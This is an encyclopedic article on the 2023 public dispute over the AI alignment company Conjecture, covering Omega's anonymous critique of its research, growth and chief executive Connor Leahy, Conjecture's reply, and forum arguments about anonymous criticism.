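# Public criticism of Conjecture's leadership and conduct in 2023

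## Conjecture and the forums where it was criticised

Conjecture is a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it to do alignment research on a larger scale than the field was doing at the time. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as a human, to arrive soon and to come from existing machine-learning methods.

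In June 2023 two anonymous authors writing as "Omega", one a technical AI safety researcher and the other a non-technical member of the same community, published a long critique of Conjecture. They objected to the company's research, rapid growth and commercial plans, and to the character of its chief executive, Leahy. Conjecture rejected the critique as a hit piece. Researchers, former colleagues and staff then debated it, mostly on two linked websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong.

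### Founding and money

Accounts differ on when Conjecture began, though the difference does not affect the later dispute. Some put the founding in late 2021. Pablo, the user who created the EA Forum's reference entry on Conjecture, gives 2022. *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) says the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. Most likely the founders had settled on the company some months before it had a staff.

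Conjecture took in roughly $10 million in 2022, most of it from venture capital. Its backers included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, according to its introductory post of April 2022, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Conjecture, 2022).

Most organisations that worked only on AI safety were then charities or university groups, so Conjecture's founders had to defend their choice to be a business. They argued that a company with products on the market could raise money faster than a charity, and that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission and to promise researchers several years of security to develop an idea. They also said they kept complete control of the company. Leahy thought that a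 for-profit would find hiring easier and would not depend on donors forever, and that existing language models already made many dull but useful business products possible. On that view, Conjecture could earn money without capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

The company still spent much of its first year seeking money from the usual funders of alignment research, which Leahy and colleagues counted among their mistakes. It took senior staff away from research, and for a few months the company shifted its research towards work that funders would easily understand. By November 2022 Leahy and colleagues had concluded that those funders could not pay for the growth the company wanted, and that it should have built products and gone to venture capitalists sooner.

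### The research programme and the turn to cognitive emulation

The first programme ran from March to November 2022 and had three strands. One concerned large language models (systems trained to continue text, such as OpenAI's GPT series). Conjecture's researchers proposed treating such a model as a simulator that can produce many different characters and processes, rather than as an agent with its own goals. Another was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations the internal parts of a neural network carry out. The team proposed that the basic units of a network might be geometric regions, which they called polytopes, rather than single neurons. Adam Shimi, previously an independent researcher, led the third strand, on the history and philosophy of alignment research.

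Conjecture deliberately spread its efforts, following what people in this field call a hits-based strategy, in which a group tries many long shots and expects most to fail, for the sake of a few large successes. After eight months it had no large success, and Leahy and colleagues acknowledged that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They resolved to concentrate on a single agenda, work in shorter cycles and publish rougher results sooner.

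Conjecture settled on an agenda called cognitive emulation, or CoEm, which it presented in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Developers ordinarily give AI systems new abilities by training larger networks with more computation, without knowing how the results work. Leahy and Alfour, who wrote the proposal, called computation that is not understood "Magic". They wanted instead to build AI systems from simpler parts that reason in human-like, inspectable steps, and to record where Magic remained. Such a system should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its builders could then predict the limits of its abilities and keep them within the human range, where laws and institutions already work tolerably well.

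Under the proposal, Conjecture would first build bounded systems, then use them to speed up research on the harder problem of aligning systems more capable than people. Conjecture acknowledged that this was a slower route to AGI than the usual one, and that CoEm offered no protection against a malicious user. It also withheld most of the technical detail, saying that other developers were racing towards more powerful systems. Outsiders therefore had little to judge beyond its stated aims.

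### The infohazard policy

This reticence followed Conjecture's internal infohazard policy, published in July 2022, which limits who may know about research that could speed up dangerous AI. The company assumed that safety work would sometimes produce such results by accident, since a researcher studying how a network works may find a way to train it faster. Staff could not even tell outsiders that the company was interested in an already published training technique, because that might draw attention to it.

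The reasoning was partly that, as a matter of arithmetic, a company that tells its whole staff everything should expect leaks. If thirty people know a secret and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 74 per cent. That chance falls to about 21 per cent if each person is 95 per cent reliable, and to about 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable.

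Conjecture's staff marked every project as secret (open to a written list of individuals), private (open to named groups) or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. A private project could be made public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outside researchers agreed. Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", was the one person with access to everything. Intentional leaks meant dismissal, and Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would decide.

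The policy departed from the founders' earlier practice, as most of their previous work had been open source. Leahy explained in the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* that the aim was to decide on each release individually, not to stop releasing work. Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, but none had publicly done so by November 2022.

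### Refine, MATS and ARENA

Conjecture also tried to bring new people into the field through Refine, an incubator that Shimi ran from August to October 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that existing training programmes paired each newcomer with an established researcher, and so reproduced that researcher's assumptions. Refine was meant to produce people with radically different research agendas of their own. Five participants, none of them British or American, received a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks studying the philosophy of science and the structure of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, defending them to Shimi and writing them up.

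Refine failed by Shimi's own measure. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scored the cohort at zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was close to established approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had moved to recruiting and training others, and one felt they needed to study more first. Shimi blamed himself for advertising only on effective altruist and rationalist sites, which drew a homogeneous crowd, and for a programme that built up a detailed model of the problem too slowly.

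The participants were happier with Refine than Shimi was. They published around 25 posts between them, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Their recommendations are weak evidence of research value, because the programme had paid and housed them, but they do suggest that Refine worked as an introduction to the field. Shimi did not run a second cohort. He thought other programmes were already doing this kind of work better, and he went back to research.

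One of those programmes was MATS (originally SERI MATS), which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Conjecture acted as fiscal sponsor, providing legal and financial infrastructure, for a London cohort of MATS and for ARENA, a course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Leahy and colleagues called this a bright spot of their first eight months, though they did not count it as direct progress on alignment. The sponsorship also gave Conjecture standing with newcomers that did not depend on its own research.

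### Connor Leahy

Leahy first drew notice in 2019, when as an undergraduate he tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a decentralised volunteer collective that built and openly released large language models. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from it. As Conjecture's chief executive, he also became a public advocate, warning of catastrophe from AI in press interviews and on podcasts, including the Clearer Thinking episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He was the only member of the company whom many people outside the field had heard speak.

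### The EA Forum and LessWrong

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good and has funded a large part of AI safety research. LessWrong is older and belongs to the rationalist community, whose members write about reasoning, decision-making and the dangers of AI. The two communities overlap heavily, and authors often post the same text on both sites. The Alignment Forum carries more technical work by a smaller group of researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

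Readers on these sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the net result is called karma. Votes from users of high standing count for more. Karma affects how prominently a post appears and so how many people see it. Comments on LessWrong also have a separate agreement score, so a reader can vote a comment up while disagreeing with it. In the replies to Conjecture's retrospective, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, wrote that he valued frankness above smooth relations with other AI organisations. His comment had 28 karma and an agreement score of minus 4. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda answered that too much frankness can destroy cooperation that would benefit everyone, and his comment had 22 karma and an agreement score of 37.

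Karma measures how one set of readers received a text, not whether its claims are right. Omega's critique reached 150 points on the EA Forum and 12 on LessWrong, although its authors posted it on both sites within hours of each other. Conjecture's own posts did well on LessWrong. The site's page for the company, *Conjecture (org)*, lists the introductory post at 197 points, the cognitive emulation proposal at 195 and the retrospective at 180.

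People in the field read these forums because much of its business happens there. Alignment researchers often publish forum posts before or instead of journal articles, and the comments serve as rough peer review. Funders and job seekers can follow a group's work and see what its peers think of it. Conjecture itself chose the Alignment Forum as its main outlet, answered readers' questions there for a weekend in April 2022, and accepted posts there as job applications. A long critique on the same forums would reach the company's potential donors, recruits and collaborators at once.

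### The collapse of FTX

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Bankman-Fried had founded, went bankrupt in November 2022. He had invested in Conjecture and been among the largest donors to effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of grants for work on catastrophic risks. Conjecture said it had discussed its plans in August 2022 with the fund's team and about 15 "regrantors", people the fund had given money to distribute. Less than two weeks after the bankruptcy, Leahy and colleagues wrote that money for alignment was short "even before factoring in recent events".

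The effect on trust lasted longer. Many effective altruists asked whether they had overlooked warnings about Bankman-Fried because he supported their causes, and criticism of leaders' character became more common on the EA Forum. Omega was writing for readers who had been through this, which helps explain why a critique of a research company discussed its chief executive's honesty at such length, though it has no bearing on whether the charges were fair.

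### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy. |
| 23 November 2022 | Leahy and colleagues publish the retrospective on Conjecture's first eight months. |
| 24 November 2022 | Shimi publishes his account of Refine and announces that he plans no new cohort. |
| 11 December 2022 | Alfour debates alignment in writing with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; Conjecture publishes the transcript in February 2024. |
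| Late 2022 | The two researchers who wrote the simulators post under the shared name "janus" leave the company. |
| Early 2023 | Conjecture releases Verbalize, a transcription product. |
| 25 February 2023 | Conjecture publishes the cognitive emulation proposal. |
| March and April 2023 | LessWrong users publish several posts questioning or answering the proposal. |
| 12 June 2023 | Omega publishes the critique of Conjecture on LessWrong and the EA Forum. |
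| 16 June 2023 | Conjecture posts a standing offer to debate AI in public; Omega issues a revised version of the critique. |
| 22 June 2023 | Clearer Thinking releases its interview with Leahy. |
| Early November 2023 | LessWrong users debate honesty in AI advocacy under the post *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*; one comment there, at 91 points, links to the cognitive emulation proposal. |
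| 27 November 2023 | A LessWrong survey of live alignment research agendas includes a link to the proposal. |

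## The critics' case against Conjecture

Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) made five criticisms of Conjecture and based four recommendations on them, about working there, funding it, how it should deal with outsiders, and how far others should treat it as a respectable part of the field. Omega withheld its authors' names, saying that signing would be professionally unwise. Some readers objected to the anonymity itself, as in the reply post *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*.

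### Purpose and fate of the series

Omega did not at first explain in the critique why it was writing about AI safety organisations. After an EA Forum user called JWS pointed this out, Omega answered that newcomers tend to apply to the most prominent organisations, which become prominent through funding, press coverage and volume of output. It said that well-informed people criticise these organisations in private conversations that junior people rarely hear, and that it wanted job seekers to have the same information. Omega made this argument in an introduction to the series, published in July 2023.

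The series covered organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding, a threshold Conjecture only just met. Omega reasoned that large organisations have the most influence on the field and can easily spare the staff to answer a few volunteers. The series left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, because others had already criticised both. Omega's first subject had been Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment group with similar funding. Omega criticised Redwood for producing too little for its money and having too little contact with academic machine learning, but still thought its research much better than Conjecture's.

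Omega deliberately wrote more about faults than merits because, it said, organisations already advertise their strengths and critics gain little by publicising weaknesses. The EA Forum user Pablo replied that critics should give their honest impression and not slant it to correct an imbalance. Omega said it was not doing so, and that its view of Conjecture happened to be negative. That may be true, but the series is still best read as one side of the case because it was meant to supply missing criticism.

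Before publishing, Omega sent drafts to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers. Conjecture asked for a rewrite and declined to answer point by point. Omega refused to rewrite the post but made its tone more neutral, particularly about Leahy, and made it clearer that he had publicly admitted a past mistake. It also cut a reference to a private conversation about research priorities and some figures on planned growth. The non-technical author later wrote that the reviewers had been a poor guide to the public reaction because they shared background knowledge that most readers lacked.

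Omega promised to write next about Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, but seems never to have published that critique. As of July 2026, its LessWrong account still had the announcement but no such post, and a reader had told Omega they regretted that the series had not continued. The omission weakens the critique of Conjecture a little. Omega thought that Anthropic had done far more than Conjecture to speed up competition between AI developers, but was unsure how to judge Anthropic overall and left the discussion for the later post. Readers therefore never saw the full reasoning behind Omega's recommendation of Anthropic's alignment team as a better place to work than Conjecture.

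### The premises

Omega first criticised Conjecture's research, because it considered an organisation's past work one of the best predictors of its future impact. It thought most of the company's public research was poor. The posts often left their assumptions unclear, reported isolated observations without testing them further, and seemed to select evidence that fitted the hypothesis. Omega acknowledged that the company was young and its researchers inexperienced, but thought that groups with similar people and much less money had done better. Cognitive emulation did not change its view, because Conjecture had withheld most of the details.

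The longest part of the critique concerned Leahy's character and trustworthiness. Omega gave four grounds, in what it considered their order of importance:

1. He and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to funders and governments, according to sources whom Omega would not name.
2. By founding EleutherAI he had helped bring about Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. This had worsened race dynamics, the competition that pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care.
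3. As an undergraduate in 2019 he had overstated his success in reproducing GPT-2.
4. He had changed his mind more than once about whether developers should release large language models to the public.

Omega argued that a chief executive's faults would matter more at Conjecture than at most companies. Leahy spoke to governments, so his conduct could affect how officials saw the whole field. He would also have to decide what to do if investors wanted capabilities research, and the infohazard policy made him the only person with access to every project. Omega pointed out that employees of technology companies often restrain their employers by protesting or leaving, as when Google withdrew from a military project called Maven after staff objected. Conjecture's employees might not know enough about their colleagues' work to do the same. This concern would apply even if Leahy were honest, because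 he could still make mistakes. Omega acknowledged that it did not know how much the secrecy limited staff in practice.

Omega's third premise was that Conjecture had grown too fast, to at least 22 people, before it had promising results. Start-ups are usually advised to stay small until they have a product that customers want, and Omega thought a research company should likewise wait until it has a promising agenda. A larger team needs more management, and people become attached to their projects, so changing direction is harder. The problem is worse in alignment, where it is much harder to tell whether an idea is working than whether a product is selling. Omega recommended a freeze on junior hiring and tentatively suggested shrinking the team.

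The fourth premise was that Conjecture had no clear plan for reconciling profit with safety. If it built a successful product on its own language models, a competitor could copy the product and run it on a better model. Conjecture would then have to either add to the race by training a leading model itself or help finance the race by paying a competitor for access to one. Omega conceded that a hard-to-copy product might avoid this problem, but did not think the transcription tool Verbalize was hard to copy.

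Omega understood that the founders held most of the voting shares and that venture capitalists owned around a third of the company. It proposed springing governance, under which an independent board would take voting control after a trigger such as a certain level of investment or signs that AGI was close. The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes.

Finally, Omega said that Conjecture engaged poorly with outsiders. It said the company had responded to private criticism defensively or with a stream of counter-arguments that missed the point, and had published nothing in peer-reviewed venues. This criticism matters mainly because a company that listened well might correct weak research or hasty growth without anyone having to warn applicants and donors.

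### From premises to recommendations

Omega listed its recommendations in rough order of importance. The table shows them as of 12 June, with Omega's reasons for each.

| Recommendation | Reasons Omega gave |
|---|---|
| Do not work at Conjecture. | Weak research; doubts about Leahy; inexperienced leaders, stretched thin by fast growth |
| Conjecture should take care with policymakers, funders and the media, and describe its standing accurately. | Alleged misrepresentation; past unilateral action; reluctance to take feedback; fast growth |
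| Do not give Conjecture more money until it addresses the main concerns. | Doubts about Leahy and the company's trustworthiness; little to show for $10 million |
| Reconsider how far to legitimise Conjecture. | "Several red flags" and a weak record |

In its advice on jobs, Omega argued that applicants could not assume Conjecture was the safer choice, because it might plausibly do more harm than good. This was its answer to the objection that even a mediocre safety company is a safer place to learn than a company racing to build more powerful AI. Omega also expected applicants to find better mentorship elsewhere.

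"Unilateral action" in the second row means acting alone on a matter that affects a whole community, when others in that community think the action is harmful. Omega feared that alarmist outreach by Conjecture would make officials and journalists less willing to listen to anyone else who warned about AI. In the critique's opening summary, Omega told the company to avoid unilateral engagement altogether, but in the full text it only asked the company to be careful.

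Omega wanted effective altruist donors to insist on stronger corporate governance because it had doubts about whether Conjecture could be trusted. Even without those doubts, it said, it would not recommend a grant, given the company's record. It would have needed to see both better governance and some high-quality work. The large funders had mostly turned Conjecture down already, so following this advice would have changed little for them in practice.

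The recommendation on legitimacy concerned smaller favours to Conjecture. The company had recruited at effective altruism career fairs. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had hosted its events, and individuals recommended it to job seekers. Omega was grateful for Conjecture's sponsorship of MATS and ARENA but wanted both programmes to find a more neutral sponsor, because participants might hesitate to criticise a company they depended on. Omega said it did not want anyone to shun Conjecture and encouraged people to keep reading its research and debating its staff.

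A reader who rejects everything Omega wrote about Leahy's character can still accept its advice on jobs and funding, because that advice is also based on Conjecture's research record. The advice about policymakers would lose most of its support, since it depends heavily on the alleged misrepresentation, for which Omega offered only confidential sources. If the research was merely at an early stage, however, Omega's argument depends much more on its doubts about Leahy.

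Omega's premise about profit plays little part in its recommendations, mainly supporting the demand for better governance. Yet one LessWrong commenter, who thought the critique read like a hit piece, reduced it to twelve points and found only three worth pursuing: the leaders' power to overturn the infohazard policy, the company's fast growth, and the balance between profit and altruism.

### The revisions of June 2023

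LessWrong still has the 12 June text. Omega revised the EA Forum version over the next four days in response to comments and kept a log of the changes. The first recommendation differs between the two versions, so it matters which one is quoted.

The original advice was "We would advise against working at Conjecture". The revised version reads "We would generally recommend working at most other AI safety organizations above Conjecture". One commenter had complained that such blanket advice needed much stronger evidence. Another, whom Omega called Bruce, asked what someone should do if their only alternative was independent research. Omega replied that few people with an offer from Conjecture would be in that position, and the revised text did not favor either option. It also said Conjecture might be the best choice for a small number of people who were excited by cognitive emulation, could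 work with little mentorship, and were confident they could resist internal pressure to do capabilities research. The new section dropped the claim that Conjecture might plausibly do more harm than good.

Omega's other main addition was a subsection on the team's limited track record. Some readers had called it unfair to judge a hits-based strategy by its early results. Omega replied that outsiders need some reason to expect a hit, and that the team's previous work can provide one. It contrasted Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had produced influential alignment work before starting it. Omega said it knew of no comparable advance by any of Conjecture's key staff. This strengthened the argument by giving a reason for pessimism that did not depend on the disputed early output.

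Omega softened its advice to job seekers but made two of the judgments behind it harsher. On 12 June it wrote that Conjecture's research, taken together, would at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a conference paper. By 16 June it thought the research would not meet even that standard. This change appears in the log as a clarification. Omega also first wrote that it was "concerned" that Leahy had shown a lack of rigour and a tendency to risky behaviour, and later stated outright that he had.

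Elsewhere in the revised text, Omega acknowledged that some researchers had found Conjecture's preliminary results useful, and listed questions about cognitive emulation that the company had not answered. Omega added no new evidence about the alleged misrepresentation. It urged readers to speak to others in the field and draw their own conclusions.

### Other people who had planned critiques

At least two other people had considered publishing their own criticism of Conjecture. One commented under Omega's post on the EA Forum that they no longer needed to. The commenter was probably the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey. Omega later credited Carey with pointing out Leahy's 99 per cent confidence that AGI would arrive by 2100, a figure that appears in the comment.

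The commenter alleged that Conjecture presented itself to investors as a product company while telling effective altruists that it was overwhelmingly focused on safety. The commenter also thought too many staff were leaving, and had heard at least half a dozen accounts from people who had worked there or considered it, none of them positive. The third main concern was overconfidence, which the commenter saw in the company's predictions about AI and in Leahy's public manner.

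How much this adds to Omega's case depends on where the commenter got the information. The allegation about investors is the closest match to Omega's own, but the comment gives no source for it, and both may have heard it from the same people. Omega said that criticism in this field spreads through private conversation, and in a small community one story can easily reach several critics. The accounts from staff and applicants look more independent. Omega had mentioned departures only as background, and the commenter had evidently gathered these accounts separately, though they too were second-hand. The point about overconfidence was also partly new, and on this point the commenter influenced Omega.

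The other would-be critic, whom Omega addressed as Oli in *Omega's Shortform*, had substantial concerns about Conjecture but strongly disagreed with Omega's critique of it. He still thought the critique's discussion of character was its most important part, and he wanted more people to examine prominent figures this way, especially after FTX collapsed. The first commenter had also spoken to someone outside Omega who shared these concerns. That person may have been Oli, so the two comments do not establish that there were three separate critics.

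## Conjecture's reply and the dispute over anonymous criticism

Conjecture's senior executives replied to Omega in a letter, which Omega printed in full at the end of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* with its own comments underneath. The executives were responding to a draft that Omega changed before publishing, so some of their complaints do not match the published text.

### The request for a rewrite

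Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it line by line. The executives said it contained inaccuracies, criticised strategies they had already dropped, and cited private conversations in too little detail for them to reply. They also objected that it included nothing positive about Leahy and presented mistakes he had publicly admitted as examples of "low-integrity" behaviour. The draft also called his release of small open models rash, but acknowledged that his arguments for it were plausible.

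A company could reasonably refuse to answer such a document point by point, because rebutting a list of accusations means accepting it as the right set of questions, and readers may remember the accusations better than the answers. Conjecture proposed that Omega ask about the company's plans and beliefs, concentrating on whatever did not make sense, before writing a summary. The executives agreed that their research output had been weak. They said their strategy was open to debate and that they had changed it before. They also offered to help create a questionnaire for every AI company to answer, and to debate anyone.

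Omega kept the format of the post but softened its tone. It later told a reader that it had added a paragraph about Leahy's change of mind because of Conjecture's feedback. In the published critique, Omega calls Leahy highly driven, credits him with delaying the release of his GPT-2 copy after listening to objections, and welcomes his public advocacy for safety. The complaint that Omega had nothing good to say about him is therefore untrue of the published version, although the praise is brief compared with the criticism.

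Omega responded to the charge that it had ignored Conjecture's current work by saying that the company had published little about cognitive emulation. This is fair, since Conjecture had chosen to withhold the details. Omega could still have asked for them, as Conjecture suggested. But according to Omega, readers had already asked in public for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind the proposal, and Conjecture had not replied. It is hard to know how much information a question-and-answer format would have produced.

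Omega turned down the offer of a debate for lack of time. A live debate would also have been awkward for anonymous authors, though Omega did not give that as a reason. Conjecture said it had occasionally refused private debates with people who would not go on record, and guessed that this was why it had a reputation for ignoring criticism. Omega said its complaint was unrelated to those refusals. They still point to an obstacle, because Conjecture wanted its critics to speak on the record and some of Omega's sources would speak only in confidence.

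### The discussions of August 2022

Conjecture's most serious charge was that Omega had used confidential material. The executives said most of the draft came from discussions and documents they had shared in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund's team and about 15 regrantors, partly in a Slack channel. They said everyone involved had a mutual duty of confidentiality. In their view, either someone had leaked the material to Omega or one of Omega's authors had taken part in the regranting, and either would be a breach of that duty. They also said that Omega had not told readers about this background and that much of the information was out of date.

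Conjecture said it had let these funders examine its strategy more deeply than almost any other AI safety organisation had allowed. It believed those conversations had then formed most of the opinions about it among leading AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area, who went on to describe the company as closed. If Conjecture was right, it had a real grievance and good reason to tell funders less next time. The executives said they would gladly publish the whole Slack discussion if the other participants agreed.

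Omega denied the charge. It said that over 90 per cent of the post was based on public information and its authors' own views, formed by talking to Conjecture and others in the field. It named three passages that Conjecture might have had in mind. Omega had cut two of them, on research priorities and planned growth, but kept the third, which alleged that Conjecture had misrepresented itself. It said that the information in this passage had not come from the August 2022 discussions. It also encouraged Conjecture to publish its past plans.

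The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines public information with impressions from private conversations, which readers cannot check. It also measures only quantity. The alleged misrepresentation, which rests on confidential sources, fills only a few paragraphs, but Omega ranked it first among its reasons for doubting Leahy.

Omega did not say where the two passages it cut had come from. Conjecture did not identify any passage as coming from the Slack channel, and neither side showed whether anyone had broken a confidence. Readers cannot tell from the published text, because the passages most likely to be at issue were removed.

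### The quarrel over OpenAI and Anthropic

Conjecture also thought the hostility arose because "certain strategic disagreements" with AI safety circles in the Bay Area were "bleeding into reputational accusations". The company had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. It thought that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, and that the Alignment Research Center's tests had helped make the model look safer than it was.

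The dispute was rooted in a disagreement about who was causing the race. Conjecture said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because they wanted to, not because investors or the market had forced them to. It argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should therefore press for a ban and strongly oppose those three companies. Omega had instead blamed Conjecture for race dynamics and recommended working at companies whose leaders, Conjecture said, had not signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

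Conjecture objected to the phrase "unilateral action" for the same reason. Accusing someone of acting alone assumes that the group's view is sensible. Conjecture thought that the Bay Area consensus had contributed heavily to the push for superintelligence, so departing from it was not a sign of recklessness.

Omega replied that it agreed with much of this. It shared the worry about effective altruists' support for the large AI companies and found Conjecture's view of the Alignment Research Center reasonable. It said that many others in the community had similar concerns, that such views had played no part in the critique, and that other companies' faults did not remove its concerns about Conjecture. The published critique partly supports Omega's reply. In it, Omega described OpenAI as "extremely harmful for the world" and said that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than either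 OpenAI or Anthropic.

Omega's advice to job seekers, however, does reflect the strategic disagreement. Omega recommended the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind over Conjecture. That advice assumes that safety researchers can do good inside companies that are building ever more powerful models, while Conjecture thought those companies should stop building them. An EA Forum commenter made a similar objection, asking whether companies racing to build bigger models were likely to solve alignment in time. The commenter thought Conjecture deserved some credit for campaigning publicly against that race.

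A reader who agrees with Conjecture on this has a reason to reject part of Omega's career advice, but Omega's judgments of the company's research, its growth and Leahy's past do not depend on the disagreement.

### Critique or balanced evaluation

An EA Forum user called TheAthenians asked Omega why it wrote critiques instead of evaluations. TheAthenians thought that a group looking only for faults would do unwarranted damage to organisations doing extremely important work, and that knowing such a group existed made the effective altruism community feel hostile. TheAthenians took no position on whether the criticisms were true. Another reader wanted less judgment of any kind and would have preferred a description of Conjecture that let readers form their own opinions.

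Omega answered that a critique can be favourable, quoting a Cambridge dictionary definition, but admitted that the word tends to sound negative. It repeated that organisations already advertise their own strengths. It also said it would never examine an individual or a small organisation so closely, but that Conjecture was large enough to rebut bad arguments easily.

These assurances do not fit the discussion of Leahy, who is an individual and the subject of the longest part of the critique. Staff and money also do not help a company rebut an allegation when its critics withhold the details. Omega conceded that Conjecture would find it difficult to address the alleged misrepresentation. Omega's argument is much stronger when applied to its criticism of the research, because the posts were public and Conjecture could have defended them with little effort.

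One reader who was considering a full-time career in AI safety was "pretty unconvinced of the key points", but welcomed the post because an "adversarial summary" would make it quicker to investigate an organisation. A critique used this way, as a list of things to ask about, does not need to be balanced. But Omega also told people where to work and what to fund, and that advice requires weighing merits against faults.

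### Anonymity and the fear of retaliation

Omega had said at the start that signing the critique would be professionally unwise. In reply to TheAthenians, it said more plainly that it wanted protection against retaliation, and pointed out that its authors were giving up credit for the work. It did not describe any retaliation by Conjecture or anyone else.

After the earlier post on Redwood Research, the critiques' non-technical author wrote on Omega's page of short posts that anonymity had improved the work, because it left less ego at stake and no reputation to protect. The author found the reception of the Conjecture post harder to take, and thought readers sometimes forgot that there were people behind the account and might have phrased their comments differently to someone with a name. The author also denied having a hidden agenda and described the critique as the views of a very small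 group on highly uncertain questions.

JWS, the EA Forum user who had asked why the series existed, accepted that anonymity is sometimes necessary but disliked it here. JWS suggested that some professional repercussions are not wholly unjustified if someone publishes a very negative assessment of an organisation and it turns out to be inaccurate. JWS also thought that anonymity prevented Omega's authors from using any trust they had earned through their work in AI safety to support claims for which the evidence was ambiguous.

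*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* went further, appealing to the right to face one's accuser. It objected to anonymous critics suggesting that an organisation should "cease hiring and funding activities" until it addressed their criticisms, which it considered obviously open to abuse. Omega's advice on hiring was narrower. Omega wanted Conjecture to hire no more junior staff until it had found promising research directions, but allowed for a few senior hires. It did want funders to wait until the company had addressed Omega's main concerns. The article also called for Omega to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest immediately, a demand Omega had partly invited by warning readers not to assume that it was unbiased or had nothing to gain. As a compromise, the article suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could review anonymous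 critics' credentials, funding and biases.

That post had apparently also come from a throwaway account. A commenter thought this helped Omega's case, because if people hid their names even to criticise an anonymous critic, they must be more afraid of speaking openly than the commenter had expected. The poster saw no inconsistency, saying that they, unlike Omega, had made no accusations that readers could not verify, and that they would gladly prove who they were if the forum introduced a procedure for it. They did not accuse Omega of bad faith, but said that someone acting in bad faith would behave in much the same way.

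The right to face an accuser applies in criminal trials, where a conviction brings punishment. Omega could only try to persuade people, though it was urging them to withhold money and staff from Conjecture. The proposed panel suits this situation better. It could have told readers, without naming the authors, whether either of them worked for a competitor or stood to gain from Conjecture's decline. It could have judged the confidential allegations only if the sources had also been willing to talk to it. Panel members without ties to either side would also have been hard to find in such a small field.

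It is unclear how much the people behind Omega had to fear. At least two other people with serious concerns about Conjecture commented from their usual accounts, so some critics felt able to speak openly, though someone looking for a first job in the field would have had more to lose.

### Claims that readers could not check

Omega was anonymous, and so were its most important sources. JWS cited, as an example, the claim that Conjecture was losing goodwill among policymakers in the United Kingdom. The writers, the sources and the policymakers were all unnamed, so JWS had "very little ability" to judge whether the claim was true. JWS thought confidential sources had turned this part of the dispute into Omega's word against Conjecture's.

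Omega was frustrated by this too. It said its sources were credible and that it could not always control how much context to give. It did not think people should stay quiet about a problem just because the evidence depended on trust. It again advised people to ask others they trusted.

This advice is useful for someone with contacts in the field, but the newcomers Omega said it was writing for are the least able to follow it. They could either believe two people whose names they did not know or disregard the allegation. Without independent information, disregarding it is more sensible, though that does not mean concluding it is false.

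JWS was also dissatisfied with some of the public evidence. Omega said that most of Conjecture's research was low quality, and JWS wanted technical reasons. JWS thought the incidents from Leahy's past counted against his character only if a reader interpreted them as Omega did. JWS acknowledged that Conjecture's reluctance to open its work to public scrutiny might explain much of the vagueness, and believed that Omega was acting in good faith, largely because it had shown both organisations its drafts and asked for corrections.

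A commenter whom Omega called Rohin was less troubled. When another commenter, addressed as Marius, complained of misleading statements and half-truths, Rohin asked him which of Omega's claims were untrue. Apart from the recommendations, Rohin could find only one claim that Marius disputed, about the motives of Conjecture's investors. Marius defended some of the research and said that staff had given him a different account of the investors, but admitted that he did not know who was right. His main complaint was that Omega had been too confident. The exchange weakens the charge that the critique was full of errors, but it does not support the confidential allegations, because outsiders knew too little about them to say whether they were wrong.

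### Twelve claims, three of them worth pursuing

The commenter who reduced the critique to twelve claims posted the summary on both sites. In paraphrase, the twelve were:

1. Conjecture spent some time publishing unfinished research.
2. It does not share the details of cognitive emulation, which looks difficult.
3. It told the government that its people were AI safety experts.
4. Some unnamed people think its work with governments may do more harm than good.
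5. Leahy used to work on capabilities.
6. As a student he said he had reproduced GPT-2, then found a bug in his code.
7. He has changed his mind about whether open models are good for alignment.
8. Leahy or the company's owners can overturn the infohazard policy.
9. Conjecture is trying to grow, although start-ups usually try to stay small.
10. Nobody outside knows how it will balance profit against altruism.
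11. Some unnamed people had bad experiences when they told Conjecture what it was doing wrong.
12. It does not seem to talk to machine-learning researchers.

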